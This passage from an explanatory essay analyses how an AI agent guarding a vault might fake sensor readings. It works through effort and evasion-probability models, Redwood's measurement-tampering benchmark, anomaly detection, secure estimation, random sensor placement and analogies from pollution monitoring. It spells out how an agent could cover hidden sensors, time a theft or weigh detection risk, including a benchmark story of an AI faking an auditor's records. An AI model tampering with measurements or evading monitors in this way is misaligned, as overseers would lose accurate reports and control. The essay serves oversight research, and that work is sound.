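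The same numbers suggest that an owner with 100 identical cameras should hide 80 of them rather than 20, if the agent cares only about fooling the monitored ones. If the owner hides 20, the agent will build a replica, which takes as much effort as 60 separate fakes, rather than fake the 80 monitored cameras separately. The replica will fool the hidden cameras too. If the owner hides 80, the agent will fake the 20 monitored cameras separately, and the hidden ones will show the theft. An agent that wants to fool every camera would use the replica in both cases.

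An agent may also be able to search for the sensors and tamper only with those it finds, like the AI in the Alignment Research Center post. Suppose a vault has 200 sites and five sensors, inspecting a site takes 0.2 units of effort, and tampering with a sensor takes 1. Searching every site then takes 40 units and tampering takes 5, for a total of 45, compared with 60 for a single fake and 200 for covering every site. But the agent may miss a sensor, or a camera may record the search before the agent reaches it. If the agent finds each sensor 95 percent of the time, it has only a 77 percent chance of finding all five.

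Christiano also argues in the post that if overseers asked the AI what an extra camera would have shown had they installed it, the correct answer may be the false picture, because the AI would have found that camera and tampered with it too. The tiny machines in the post's more extreme case could make their fakes pass almost any experiment. If someone cracked an egg, the machines would simulate the sound and produce a yolk. Even a wide variety of sensors would not make a single fake much harder for an agent that could do this.

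So far the agent has counted only its effort. Suppose it also treats being caught as equal to another 200 units of effort. A single fake that takes 60 units then has to work more than 80 percent of the time to be worth choosing over honest work, which takes 100. A fake that works 90 percent of the time has an expected total of 80 units, and one that works 75 percent of the time has an expected total of 110. Overseers can therefore encourage honesty by making fakes less reliable, even if they cannot make them harder to produce, but only if the agent minds being caught.

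All this assumes that the agent can do the task. If it has no way to keep the burglar out, it cannot succeed honestly, and better sensors will only lead it to produce better fakes. The overseers would then have to keep the penalty low when the agent admits that it cannot protect the diamond.

### How capability changes the costs

If a more capable agent can do everything with a tenth of the effort, it makes the same choices as before. Covering a site now takes 0.1 units of effort, the single fake takes 6, and honest work takes 10. How greater capability affects the agent's choices depends on which of these falls fastest.

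The effort needed to cover every plausible site probably falls quickly as an agent becomes more capable. The agent may use more clues to narrow down the sites, spend less time on each fake, and make fewer mistakes. False images are easy to produce once it controls the feed. Physical fakes depend more on materials and on what the agent can reach, so the effort they take may fall more slowly, at least while the agent has to work with the equipment in the vault.

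Greater capability also makes honest work easier, as the stronger agents' better results on Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests suggest. If this pattern holds for other tasks, more capable agents will sometimes have no incentive to cheat. The pattern seems least likely to hold for tasks where the difficulty is outside the agent's control, such as stopping a burglar who is also getting better.

An agent can switch suddenly from honest work to tampering. Suppose honest work takes 100 units of effort and the easiest fake takes 120, and the effort needed for the fake slowly falls. The agent protects the diamond when the fake takes 110 units, and still does at 101, but replaces it at 99. The readings look equally good throughout, so the overseers get no warning unless one of the fakes fails. ARC fears a similar outcome if developers keep improving their measurements in response to each problem.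 The resulting systems might work well for a long time and then, "abruptly and catastrophically", disempower humanity.

ARC also lists some advantages for the defenders. They can use AI systems to design sensors and look for weaknesses in them. They only have to decide whether a set of records could be the result of tampering, not prove that it was, and they can reject anything that looks avoidably odd. Many of the most worrying plans involve building another agent to do the tampering, and defenders can watch for that step. ARC says it would be "kind of insane" today to imagine a human rebellion that succeeded and left no trace. That is a fair point about people, whose plans involve many participants and a lot of physical evidence, but it is less reassuring about an AI that already runs the building and its records.

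### What failed attempts leave behind

The p^n formula also implies that an agent still learning to tamper should leave a lot of evidence, because the sensors disagree when only some of its fakes work. If it fakes three sensors independently and each fake works half the time, the sensors will disagree in 75 percent of attempts. That falls to 27 percent if each fake works 90 percent of the time, and to 3 percent if each works 99 percent of the time.

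Roger and colleagues argue that disagreement between sensors separates tampering from honest failure. Clumsy tampering tends to produce mixed readings, while clumsy honest work tends to produce consistently bad ones. For example, if an AI hacks one of two cameras, their footage conflicts, but if an honest guard fails, both cameras show an empty pedestal.

The argument has exceptions. The Alignment Research Center post describes an AI that first commits to a digital fingerprint of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts power to its motors if it departs from them. Any slip then stops the tampering and leaves no half-finished fake. A single fake can also fail without causing a conflict between sensors, since a poor replica looks equally poor to every camera. Nor does a mismatch show who caused it. An AI that successfully protects the diamond and the cameras from a hacker may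 look much like one that did the hacking.

In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built a benchmark on this idea. Its purpose was to test whether the internal activity of a model that predicts measurements reveals which good readings are false. The researchers gave each model a trusted set of examples without tampering and a larger untrusted set with some. The hard cases were the "fake positives", where every measurement looked good and the outcome was bad. The models were small even for the time:

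| Dataset | Measurements | Model size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three properties of a simulated vault | 350 million parameters | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An auditor's three checks on an AI's profits | 1.4 billion | Best method far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | 7 billion | Best method beat the baselines but fell well short of training on true labels |
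| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 software tests | 2 billion | No method beat the baselines |

In one of the stories, an AI that cannot make its profit target fakes several kinds of sensor. It builds a copy of the bank's website, tricks the auditor into using it, invents a network of customers with matching transaction records, and prepares a separate voice for each customer in case the auditor calls.

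The most successful method, "probing for evidence of tampering", used a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. The classifier learned to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed, which suggested failed tampering. The researchers hoped it would also flag tampering that had falsified every measurement. On the diamond dataset, it distinguished real successes from fake ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Another classifier, based on any difference between untrusted and trusted examples, scored 0.91.

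A third method, exclusion fine-tuning, scored 0.89. It kept training the model on individual measurements but left out the untrusted examples with all-good readings when training its overall verdict. The researchers hoped that the verdict would then depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering. A simpler version that should not have had this effect scored 0.90, so the effect probably doesn't explain the method's score.

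The diamond scores may depend heavily on how the researchers generated the programs. Replacing the Python keywords with arbitrary letters barely changed the results, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than an understanding of code. The two datasets with the weakest results were also those where failed tampering left no strong evidence. This fits the argument, but the models also predicted the measurements less accurately on those datasets. Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores on function correctness mainly to the models' poor predictions of both the test results and whether the program was correct. They could not tell whether the failures on the two datasets were due to real weaknesses in the methods or to unrealistic datasets.

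In one variation, the researchers added a statement to each story about whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe for evidence then stopped working, apparently because it had learned to detect whether someone would notice the tampering. An agent that thinks carefully about what S2 will show may cause the same problem without any added statement. Training an entire model instead of a small probe to predict the evidence worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

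No agent in the benchmark was trying to avoid detection, because the researchers had prepared the examples in advance. They expected training to push a real agent to leave little evidence, which would also deprive the probe of the failures it learns from. They suggested that people could write examples of partial tampering, or developers could train a model to tamper in a safer environment.

Later results are mixed. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) describes a method that learns several concepts that all fit the trusted examples but disagree about new ones. The method performed competitively on the Redwood benchmark without using the untrusted measurements, which would be useful if an agent left few inconsistent readings to learn from.

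Other researchers have worked on the broader problem of noticing when a model reaches a familiar result in an unfamiliar way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed this as a way to tell whether a diamond is still in the vault or a hacked camera or fake diamond only makes it look that way. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports experiments with models trained to behave differently in two contexts. On tasks other than arithmetic, detection worked much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B, although both had received the same training. Llama's internal activity differed less between the contexts, so a detector had less to find. EleutherAI called the results discouraging.

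The highest scores come from an easier problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested three versions of a detector on an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that changes its answers, and reported AUROCs between 0.968 and 0.997. When 5 percent of the supposedly clean reference images contained the same pattern, the best version dropped from 0.997 to 0.878. A different backdoor in the reference images had almost no effect. For the vault, this suggests that a detector could tolerate a few unnoticed thefts in its trusted data but would lose accuracy if those thefts used the same trick it was meant to catch.

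### How many honest sensors it takes to recover the truth

Overseers who see a mismatch know that something is wrong, but not which sensor to believe. Control engineers have studied this problem because attackers have interfered with industrial systems. In January 2000, someone broke into the controllers of a sewage system in Queensland, Australia, and released a million liters of sewage into a park, a river and hotel grounds.

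Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a system that changes by a known rule while several sensors report on it:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the true state and A determines how it changes. C gives the readings the sensors would produce without tampering, and e is what the attacker adds to them. e is zero for sensors the attacker does not control and can be anything for the others. The overseers do not know which sensors the attacker controls.

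Suppose the attacker controls q sensors. The researchers prove that the overseers can always recover the true state if and only if every pair of possible states would produce different honest readings on more than 2q sensors at some point in the record. If two states differ on only 2q sensors, an attacker who alters q of them can make the readings fit either state equally well.

So no method can guarantee recovery once half the sensors are corrupt. The limit is 4 corrupt sensors out of 10, or 49 out of 100. Almost all systems of this type can tolerate that many, in the sense that the exceptions have measure zero. Noticing a conflict takes only one uncorrupted sensor that can tell the two states apart, provided the overseers know what its reading should be.

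Finding the corrupt sensors can take a lot of computation. The most reliable method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the readings, and this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 sensors out of 50. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) notes that earlier methods also need a number of monitors that grows combinatorially with the number of attacked sensors. Fawzi and his coauthors propose a faster method that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of sensors involved. Their method requires a stricter condition, which is that for any two states, no group of q sensors may account for half or more of the total difference in the readings.

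The theorem assumes that the overseers know the system's rules and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider the second assumption realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with estimating the state. A vault AI that can take over cameras faster than the overseers compare their readings would violate this assumption.

A counterfeit diamond causes a different problem, because the cameras are untouched and correctly report an object that looks like a diamond. Suppose the vault has 100 cameras, a scale and a heat probe, and the replica differs from the diamond only in weight and heat conduction. Only the scale and the probe can tell the two apart, and the condition requires more than 2q such instruments to tolerate q corrupt ones. The overseers therefore cannot tolerate even one, because if an agent falsifies the scale, it will disagree with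 the probe and they will have no way to tell which is right. Adding cameras would not help, but adding a third instrument that can detect the replica would let them tolerate one corrupt instrument.

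## Placing the hidden sensors at random

Maxwell's check is strongest while the AI does not suspect that S2 exists. Security engineers distrust such "security through obscurity" because a single leak can ruin it. Overseers can answer this objection by making the method public. They would let the AI know the candidate sites, the number of held-out sensors and that they chose the sites at random, and would keep secret only which sites they drew.

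### A public method and a secret key

This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed for military ciphers in 1883. He wanted a cipher that would still protect messages after the enemy had captured a full description of it. Only the key had to stay secret, and the correspondents had to be able to memorize it and change it at will. Cryptographers assume that opponents will eventually learn how a system works, whether by bribing staff, stealing equipment or taking it apart.

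The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* contrasts such ciphers with steganography, which works only if nobody notices that a message exists. Maxwell's S2 is more like steganography, while randomly placed sensors are more like a cipher whose key is the random draw. The cipher is the better model when the AI is capable, because such an AI can probably guess that hidden sensors exist but cannot deduce the result of a fair draw.

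A good key is also easy to change. Overseers might move three cameras in an afternoon, but they cannot easily make an AI forget that they hide cameras.

The overseers have to choose the site with dice or a random number generator, because their own preferences are predictable. In the earlier example of a vault with 16 sites, four of them on the ceiling, a fair draw puts the sensor on the ceiling 25 percent of the time. If the overseers instead chose the ceiling 75 percent of the time, an agent that knew this could cover the four ceiling sites and escape detection three times out of four. The overseers also have to keep the result of the draw off any computer that the agent can read.

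Three hidden sensors can be placed among 100 sites in 161,700 ways. A cipher with that few keys would be easy to break, because a codebreaker could try them all on an intercepted message. The agent cannot test its guesses as safely, because a wrong guess produces a mismatch. But it can cover many sites at once, which is like trying many keys together.

### The chance of covering every sensor

Suppose the overseers place k sensors at random among N sites, with every combination equally likely, and the agent covers m sites without knowing the draw. The first sensor is at a covered site with probability m/N. If it is, the agent has covered m − 1 of the remaining N − 1 sites, so the second sensor is at a covered site with probability (m − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these gives the evasion probability:

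evasion probability = m/N × (m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1) = C(m, k) / C(N, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k sites from m, so the evasion probability is the share of possible draws that fall entirely within the covered sites. The formula assumes that every fake works and that the agent has to cover each site separately. The second assumption fails for a fake such as a good replica, which would fool the sensors wherever they were.

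For 100 candidate sites, the formula gives:

| Sites the agent covers | Evasion probability with 3 sensors | Evasion probability with 10 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 0.06% |
| 80 | 51% | 10% |
| 90 | 73% | 33% |
| 95 | 86% | 58% |
| 99 | 97% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Three sensors will usually detect an agent that can cover half the sites, but not one that can cover 90 sites. Increasing the number of sensors to ten cuts the second agent's chance of escaping detection from 73 to 33 percent. Adding sensors doesn't help if the agent can cover every site.

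If all the sites are equally useful and equally easy to cover, no method of choosing them gives the overseers a better guarantee than a uniform random draw. An agent that picks its m sites uniformly at random has a C(m, k)/C(N, k) chance of covering all k of the overseers' sites, whichever ones they chose. An agent that knows the overseers' habits can do at least this well, but it can't do better if they draw uniformly. But if the overseers know of a few sites that the agent cannot reach, they should put the sensors there.

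Each extra site the agent covers helps it more than the one before. With three sensors, covering the 50th site adds 0.7 percentage points to the evasion probability, while covering the 100th adds 3. If every site takes the same effort to cover, the agent should therefore either not tamper at all or cover every site it can reach.

### Whether the risk deters an AI

A random draw may also discourage tampering. Suppose the agent gains g over honest work if it succeeds and loses L if the overseers catch it. If its evasion probability is p, tampering pays on average only when

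p × g − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L/(g + L)

If the loss is three times the gain, the agent tampers only when its probability of evasion is above 75 percent, and otherwise behaves honestly. To reach that probability, it must be able to cover at least 91 of the 100 sites against three sensors, or 98 against ten. If it can cover 99 sites against three sensors, only a loss more than 32 times the gain will deter it. If it can cover all 100, no loss is large enough.

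An AI may not have such a loss. If it wants only a high reward in the current episode, L is zero once the overseers have finalized its score. The threat then doesn't deter it, but it also has no reason to cover the held-out sites.

An AI that wants to stay in use has something to lose, though perhaps not much. If it expects its developers to replace it with a newer model in a few months anyway, being honest keeps it in use only for those months. Its gain from tampering could also be enormous if a successful theft would put it beyond the overseers' control. With a gain 100 times the loss, it would tamper at any evasion probability above 1 percent, so three sensors would not deter even an agent that could cover only half the sites. Deterrence is therefore least reliable when the AI has the most to gain, and the overseers then have to rely on the chance of catching it.

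To be deterred, the agent also has to believe the sensors exist. Maxwell's S2 cannot deter an AI that doesn't know about it, but overseers who use a public method can demonstrate that the threat is real, for example by showing the AI old footage from sites they no longer use. The disadvantage is that an agent that would never have thought of hidden cameras now knows it should cover as many sites as it can. Publicity does little harm if the AI would have suspected the cameras anyway, but with a less capable system the overseers may lose a useful advantage.

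### Opponents who know the odds

Game theorists have studied how to inspect someone who knows the inspector's strategy. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect. The inspectee might, for example, be stealing nuclear material a little at a time. If the inspector followed a fixed plan, the inspectee would steal whenever no inspection was due. The inspector would likewise time inspections to catch an inspectee who followed a fixed plan, so both have to act at random.

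The inspector usually doesn't know whether earlier thefts have succeeded, just as the overseers of a vault wouldn't know about tampering they had missed. Under von Stengel's assumptions, the inspector doesn't need to know this, because the best inspection probabilities depend on how many inspections and periods are left and on the size of the penalty, not on how much the inspectee has already stolen.

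Announcing the odds can even help the inspector. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leadership" for announcing a strategy and committing to it. In von Stengel's game, if the inspector commits to the same random schedule that would be best without an announcement, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Without the commitment, the inspectee would sometimes steal. The inspector gains only if the inspectee has something to lose, so the benefit would not extend to an AI that doesn't mind being caught.

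Security forces have used similar ideas. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems based on Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. One assigned road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigned armed marshals to US flights. Both are designed for attackers who may have watched long enough to learn the odds of guards being in each place, but who don't know where the guards will be on a particular day.

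Defenders may not know whether an attacker has been watching them. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games this doesn't matter, because the best strategy against an attacker who has been watching is also a best response to one who has seen nothing. The result requires that any guard who can protect a group of targets can also protect just some of them. The result often fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once, so overseers cannot simply apply it to an agent that covers 90 sites. In the simplest vault they don't need it, because choosing the sensor locations uniformly at random gives the agent the same chance of evasion whether or not it knows the odds.

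All this assumes that the draw stays secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two routes to two targets and one perfect sensor. The defender scores 1 for each attack the sensor detects and −1 for each one it misses. The attacker scores 3 for an undetected attack and −1 for a detected one. An attacker who knows where the sensor is will use only the other route, so the defender scores −1. If the defender places the sensor by tossing a coin, and the attacker knows this but not the result, the attacker does best to use both routes. The sensor then catches one attack and misses the other, so the defender scores 0.

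If the attacker learns how the coin landed, the benefit disappears. Lin and colleagues show that, in general, a defender whose random choice becomes known before the attack can do no better on average than by using the best fixed arrangement.

Hiding the draw also makes the attacker's planning harder. An attacker who knows where the sensors are can find the safest route by solving a shortest-path problem, which computers do quickly, but finding the best route from the odds alone is NP-hard in general. This is still weak protection. On small networks, an approximate method found the attacker's best response in 992 of 1,000 cases, so overseers should not count on an AI failing to do the calculation.

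### When to announce where the sensors are

Overseers with several vaults also have to decide whether to reveal which ones they are watching. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, considers the same choice for police who want to stop drivers from speeding. If there are too few police to deter anyone who doesn't know where they are, announcing their locations at least slows traffic there. If the average risk of being caught is high enough to deter drivers everywhere, the police should keep their locations secret. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning difficult may do better if they know exactly what the test will cover, while a vaguer standard suits more able students.

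Suppose there are ten vaults, each with 100 candidate sites and a separate copy of an AI that can cover 90 of them. The overseers have enough equipment to put ten sensors in each of four vaults. If they announce which four, the copies in those vaults have an evasion probability of 33 percent, and the other six face no risk. If they draw the four vaults secretly, every copy has an average evasion probability of 73 percent:

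| Loss if caught | Evasion probability needed | Overseers announce the four vaults | Overseers keep them secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | Above 50% | Six copies tamper | All ten tamper |
| Three times the gain | Above 75% | Six copies tamper | None tamper |

The announcement reveals only which vaults have sensors. If it also gave their positions, the agent could cover those ten sites and ignore the rest.

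Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, likewise find that police trying to minimize crime may do best to concentrate surveillance in occasional bursts instead of spreading it evenly.

The comparison with drivers leaves out an advantage the overseers have. Catching one copy of an AI is evidence about every copy, whereas catching one speeding driver reveals little about the others. If the overseers keep the four vaults secret and all ten copies tamper, the chance that all four sets of sensors miss it is about 1 percent. If they announce the four vaults, only the six unwatched copies tamper, and no held-out sensor can catch them. So when a small loss doesn't deter the AI, announcing the vaults prevents some tampering but may leave the overseers believing that the system is honest. Secrecy is better if they mainly want to find out whether it is honest.

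### How a draw can leak

*The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) explains that attackers in these models cannot see the actual deployment because they have to plan before the defender draws it at random. An AI in a vault, however, may have months to look for sensors that are already there.

Each sensor the agent finds makes evasion easier. If an agent that can cover 90 of 100 sites finds one of the three sensors, it can cover that one and 89 other sites, which raises its chance of evasion from 73 to 81 percent. Finding a second raises it to 90 percent. The damage is limited because the sensor sites are drawn independently, so finding one sensor gives no clue to where the others are.

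A careless random draw could reveal much more. Suppose the sites are divided equally among four walls, and the overseers choose a wall at random and put all three sensors on it. Each site is as likely to hold a sensor as before, but an agent that finds one sensor now has to cover only the other 24 sites on that wall to be certain of success.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two guards and four targets. If nothing leaks, the defender's best strategy protects each of the first two targets two-thirds of the time and each of the other two one-third of the time, for an expected score of 0. If the attacker can see whether someone is guarding target 1, and the guards always protect either the first pair or the second, the attacker can infer the whole arrangement and the defender's expected score falls to −4/3. Choosing at random among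 more pairs, while protecting each target just as often, improves the score to −8/9.

The best strategy has an expected score of −1/3. It always protects target 1 and randomizes only the second guard, so the attacker learns nothing about the second guard's location by looking at target 1. Similarly, if overseers know that the agent can see a particular site, they should either always or never put a sensor there, and randomize placement among the other sites. Xu and colleagues also find that the best strategy is easy to compute without leaks but much harder to compute when any target might leak.

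An agent can learn from a successful theft too. If it covers 90 sites and nobody reacts, it has reason to think that those sites include all three sensors. As long as the sensors stay where they are, it can keep stealing with the same sites covered at no further risk, so its chance of getting away with ten thefts is 73 percent, the same as for one. If the overseers draw new sites before each theft, that chance falls to about 4 percent.

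But moving sensors may expose them, since the agent might see a technician carrying a ladder. The overseers could avoid this by installing identical housings at all 100 sites and remotely changing which ones contain a working sensor. The working sensors would then have to draw no more power and send no more data than the others, as far as the agent could tell.

Adding sites helps a lot if the agent's capacity stays the same. An agent that can cover 90 sites has a 73 percent chance of evading three sensors among 100 sites, but only a 9 percent chance among 200. If it can cover 180 of the 200, the chance is back to 73 percent. The overseers will also eventually run out of sites with a useful view.

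### Sensors whose behavior keeps changing

The random secret can be something other than a location. Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2017), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach*, consider an attacker who can read and alter every sensor signal and every command in an industrial plant. If the attacker also knows how the plant works, they can defeat ordinary monitoring by calculating how their sabotage will change each reading and subtracting that change. The detector then raises an alarm no more often than it would without an attack.

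Their remedy is to add physical quantities that depend on the state of the plant in a way that keeps changing, along with sensors to measure them. Leaving out random noise, the added quantities z change as follows:

z(t+1) = A₁(t) z(t) + A₂(t) x(t) + B(t) u(t)

Here x is the state of the plant and u is the set of commands. The matrices A₁, A₂ and B determine how strongly each influences the added quantities, and they change at random at every step. The attacker knows how likely each possible value is, but not the actual values. The operator generates them with a random number generator and keeps its starting number, or seed, secret. For the added quantities, Weerakkody and Sinopoli suggest measuring waste heat under changing conditions or adding electrical circuits with variable resistors.

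A version for the vault might use a scale under the pedestal that reads a × weight + b, where a and b change every minute according to a secret sequence. Suppose a thief replaces the 10-gram diamond with a 9-gram copy when a is 2 and b is 5. The scale reads 23, but the diamond would have given 25. Even if the agent knew where the scale was and controlled its output, it wouldn't know what to report, because without knowing a it can't tell whether to add 1, 2 or 3 to the reading.

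If only a changed and the agent knew that b was 5, it could subtract 5 from the reading, divide by 9, multiply by 10 and add the 5 back to get the correct 25. So the sensor needs enough changing parts that the agent cannot work them out from what it sees. These parts also have to change quickly, because the longer they stay the same, the easier they are to identify. A copy with exactly the right weight would need no correction and would pass regardless.

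The plant's controller ignores the added readings when it chooses its commands. Weerakkody and Sinopoli prove that the commands therefore contain no information about the current random values. Excluding a held-out sensor from the AI's score has a similar benefit, since the AI cannot learn about the sensor from its rewards.

They also derive limits on how accurately an attacker can estimate what the operator expects to see. These limits come from missing information rather than a lack of computing power, so a more intelligent agent could not overcome them by thinking harder. It could still steal the seed or measure the changing parts directly. The analysis is theoretical, and the limits are hard to calculate exactly.

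Such sensors might also show which readings to trust. In an earlier paper, *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems*, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2016) point out that limits on how many corrupt sensors a system can tolerate, like the one Fawzi and colleagues proved, matter only if the attacker knows how the plant works. Hiding the plant's workings could let it withstand larger attacks or manage with fewer sensors.

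### Forecasting sensors that nobody installed

Maxwell's second idea uses random placement to train the predictor. The overseers repeatedly choose a random position and direction for a sensor, install it and record what it shows. The predictor learns to forecast these readings from the AI's actions and the sensor's latitude, longitude, height and three orientation angles. If it learns the general pattern, the overseers can use it to predict what a sensor would show anywhere in the vault, even where they have never put one.

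This would remove the limit on the number of sensors. A plan that sent false images to 90 of 100 sites would have a good chance of evading three real cameras, but before anyone carried it out, the overseers could ask for forecasts from all 100 sites and see the theft in the other ten.

Maxwell extends the idea to different types of sensor, including ones that exist only as a written description. Another AI could search for a "pivotal" sensor, one whose readings would change a person's verdict from "diamond protected" to "diamond stolen". For example, the AI might suggest weighing the burglar on the way in and on the way out. Maxwell would restrict the search to simple instruments, because a more exotic one might change the person's mind through manipulation instead of evidence.

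Christiano objects, in the Alignment Research Center post, that every training example describes a real sensor. A predictor's model of the world may be good enough to identify which sensors exist. When the overseers describe one that doesn't, the predictor could treat the description as a false entry that someone typed into the dataset, and forecast what would follow from that. This may be the more natural behavior, because training never required the predictor to work out what a nonexistent sensor would show.

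The objection applies most clearly to a predictor that has discovered which sites have sensors. A predictor that doesn't know this can't dismiss a description of an ordinary camera at an ordinary site as false. But the overseers would have to keep the draw secret from the predictor as well as the planner, even though the predictor's job is to understand the vault as well as possible.

Maxwell replies that this failure would at least be easy to notice, since the predictor might produce nothing but static. Overseers could also train against it. They would film the whole vault with one camera, mount a microphone on the wall, and then record the vault again with both devices. The predictor would have to forecast the microphone's recording from the first film, which shows a bare wall. A predictor that assumed a missing microphone records nothing would do badly.

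Maxwell acknowledges that the predictor might instead learn how the overseers edit their data. Christiano adds that if people produce the training answers by estimating what an imaginary sensor would show, the predictor may learn to reproduce their estimates, including their mistakes. The overseers would then have the same problem as with the human simulator.

The forecasts could mislead even if the predictor worked as intended. If a plan consists of fixed actions, a camera at an uncovered site will show the theft. But if the AI plans to search for cameras and tamper with them, the forecast may accurately predict a false picture. Christiano concludes that overseers who can rely only on sensors that exist must go back to installing many of them and hoping the AI can't tamper with them all.

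## Surprise inspections and marks the agent cannot copy

An agent has time to find a hidden sensor that stays in the vault. Overseers can instead keep the time of a check secret. If they bring in a new camera after the agent has acted, the agent cannot have found that camera beforehand. A false image sent to S1 will not affect what the new camera records. To escape detection, the agent must have changed the vault itself, perhaps by leaving a replica on the pedestal, or it must keep up the deception and extend it to the new camera.

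### After training, after the act, or at random

Maxwell pointed out that sensors the overseers install after training are missing from the training data. But the agent is running the vault while the sensors record, so it may notice them. Installing sensors after training works best against an agent that cannot learn while running the vault.

A sensor brought in after the act works best if the agent is no longer running. Suppose the overseers switch off the AI, cut the power to the vault and walk in with a battery-powered camera. This ends any deception that needs a running computer and leaves only physical fakes. A replica would still fool the camera, though a scale or a heat probe might expose it. If the agent, or another program it started, is still running, it can detect the new camera and respond.

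Checks at random times are meant for an agent that is always present and knows that checks happen, but not when. To avoid being caught, it must either keep up the deception constantly or restore the scene between the first sign of a check and the check itself. If the stolen diamond is an hour's drive away, ten minutes' warning is not enough to return it. But an agent can switch on a false data feed in a fraction of a second, so the inspectors should bring their own instruments.

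An agent that expects an inspection sooner or later will prefer a fake that lasts to one that needs constant upkeep. Late inspections may therefore push it toward a replica, and a dense grid of monitored cameras can do the same.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows what can happen when the people being monitored know the schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether counties meet legal limits on airborne particles. Many of these monitors used to run only one day in six, because technicians had to collect and analyze the filters by hand. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it ran daily. The agency published the dates in advance.

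*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a satellite to measure the air on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates particle levels from the way they scatter and absorb sunlight. It worked much like a held-out sensor, because the EPA did not judge counties by its readings and polluters had no reason to fool it. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, particle pollution between 2001 and 2013 averaged 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when the air had recently been clean.

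Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day monitor closed, the gap at that site disappeared because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have run and changed little on the others. This suggests that people had been briefly cutting pollution on the days the monitor ran, rather than moving it to other days.

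Local governments, which face penalties if a county fails, may have contributed to the gap. On monitored days, they were about 10 percent more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy. But Zou estimates that monitoring influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings probably explain little of the gap.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used estimates that combined satellite, weather and ground data for 2014 to 2020. It reports that pollution around monitors that ran one day in three was about 9 percent higher on days when they were off. The result for monitors that ran one day in six was inconclusive. Zou had earlier found almost the reverse, with a clear gap at six-day sites and no significant gap at three-day sites. The two studies used different years and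 measurements, which may explain the disagreement, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

When the inspectors examined sites individually, 35.7 percent of those that ran intermittently had worse air on average while they were off, and some had cleaner air. The inspectors did not find malicious behavior at any particular site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

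Pollution was also about 4 percent higher when daily monitors were off. These monitors have no scheduled days off, so they miss a day only for reasons such as maintenance, which the local agency running them can often schedule. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test of whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect the air to get worse. Such a pattern is hard to spot by hand. In one audit, the EPA examined about 20 data points from a district whose fine-particle records alone would contain about 446,000. An AI that maintains its own cameras could likewise schedule their cleaning to coincide with a theft.

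An agent that can see the readings doesn't need the timetable. In 2017, Texas gave a company pollution data from a nearby monitor every five minutes. According to a news report that the EPA Office of Inspector General cites, the company used the data to change its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. Giving the company this data is like letting the AI watch the feed from S2.

In December 2024, the EPA limited the release of the monitoring schedule, and it has agreed to build a tool that screens sites against other measurements. Withholding the schedule may not help much if monitors still run every third day, because anyone who sees a technician collect a filter can count forward to later sampling days. Random dates would prevent this, but the EPA had chosen regular ones to reduce costs for the states.

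### Random inspections of nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have worked out how often random checks need to happen. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections for the more sensitive materials and a week's notice for others. For short-notice random inspections, it chooses the date at random and gives less warning.

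In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (2006), Boyer, Gordon and Jo designed such a scheme for plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA aimed for a 50 percent chance of detecting within a year that 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, had been diverted. For highly enriched uranium, which is much closer to weapons use, it aimed to detect the secret production of 25 kilograms within a month, with "high confidence".

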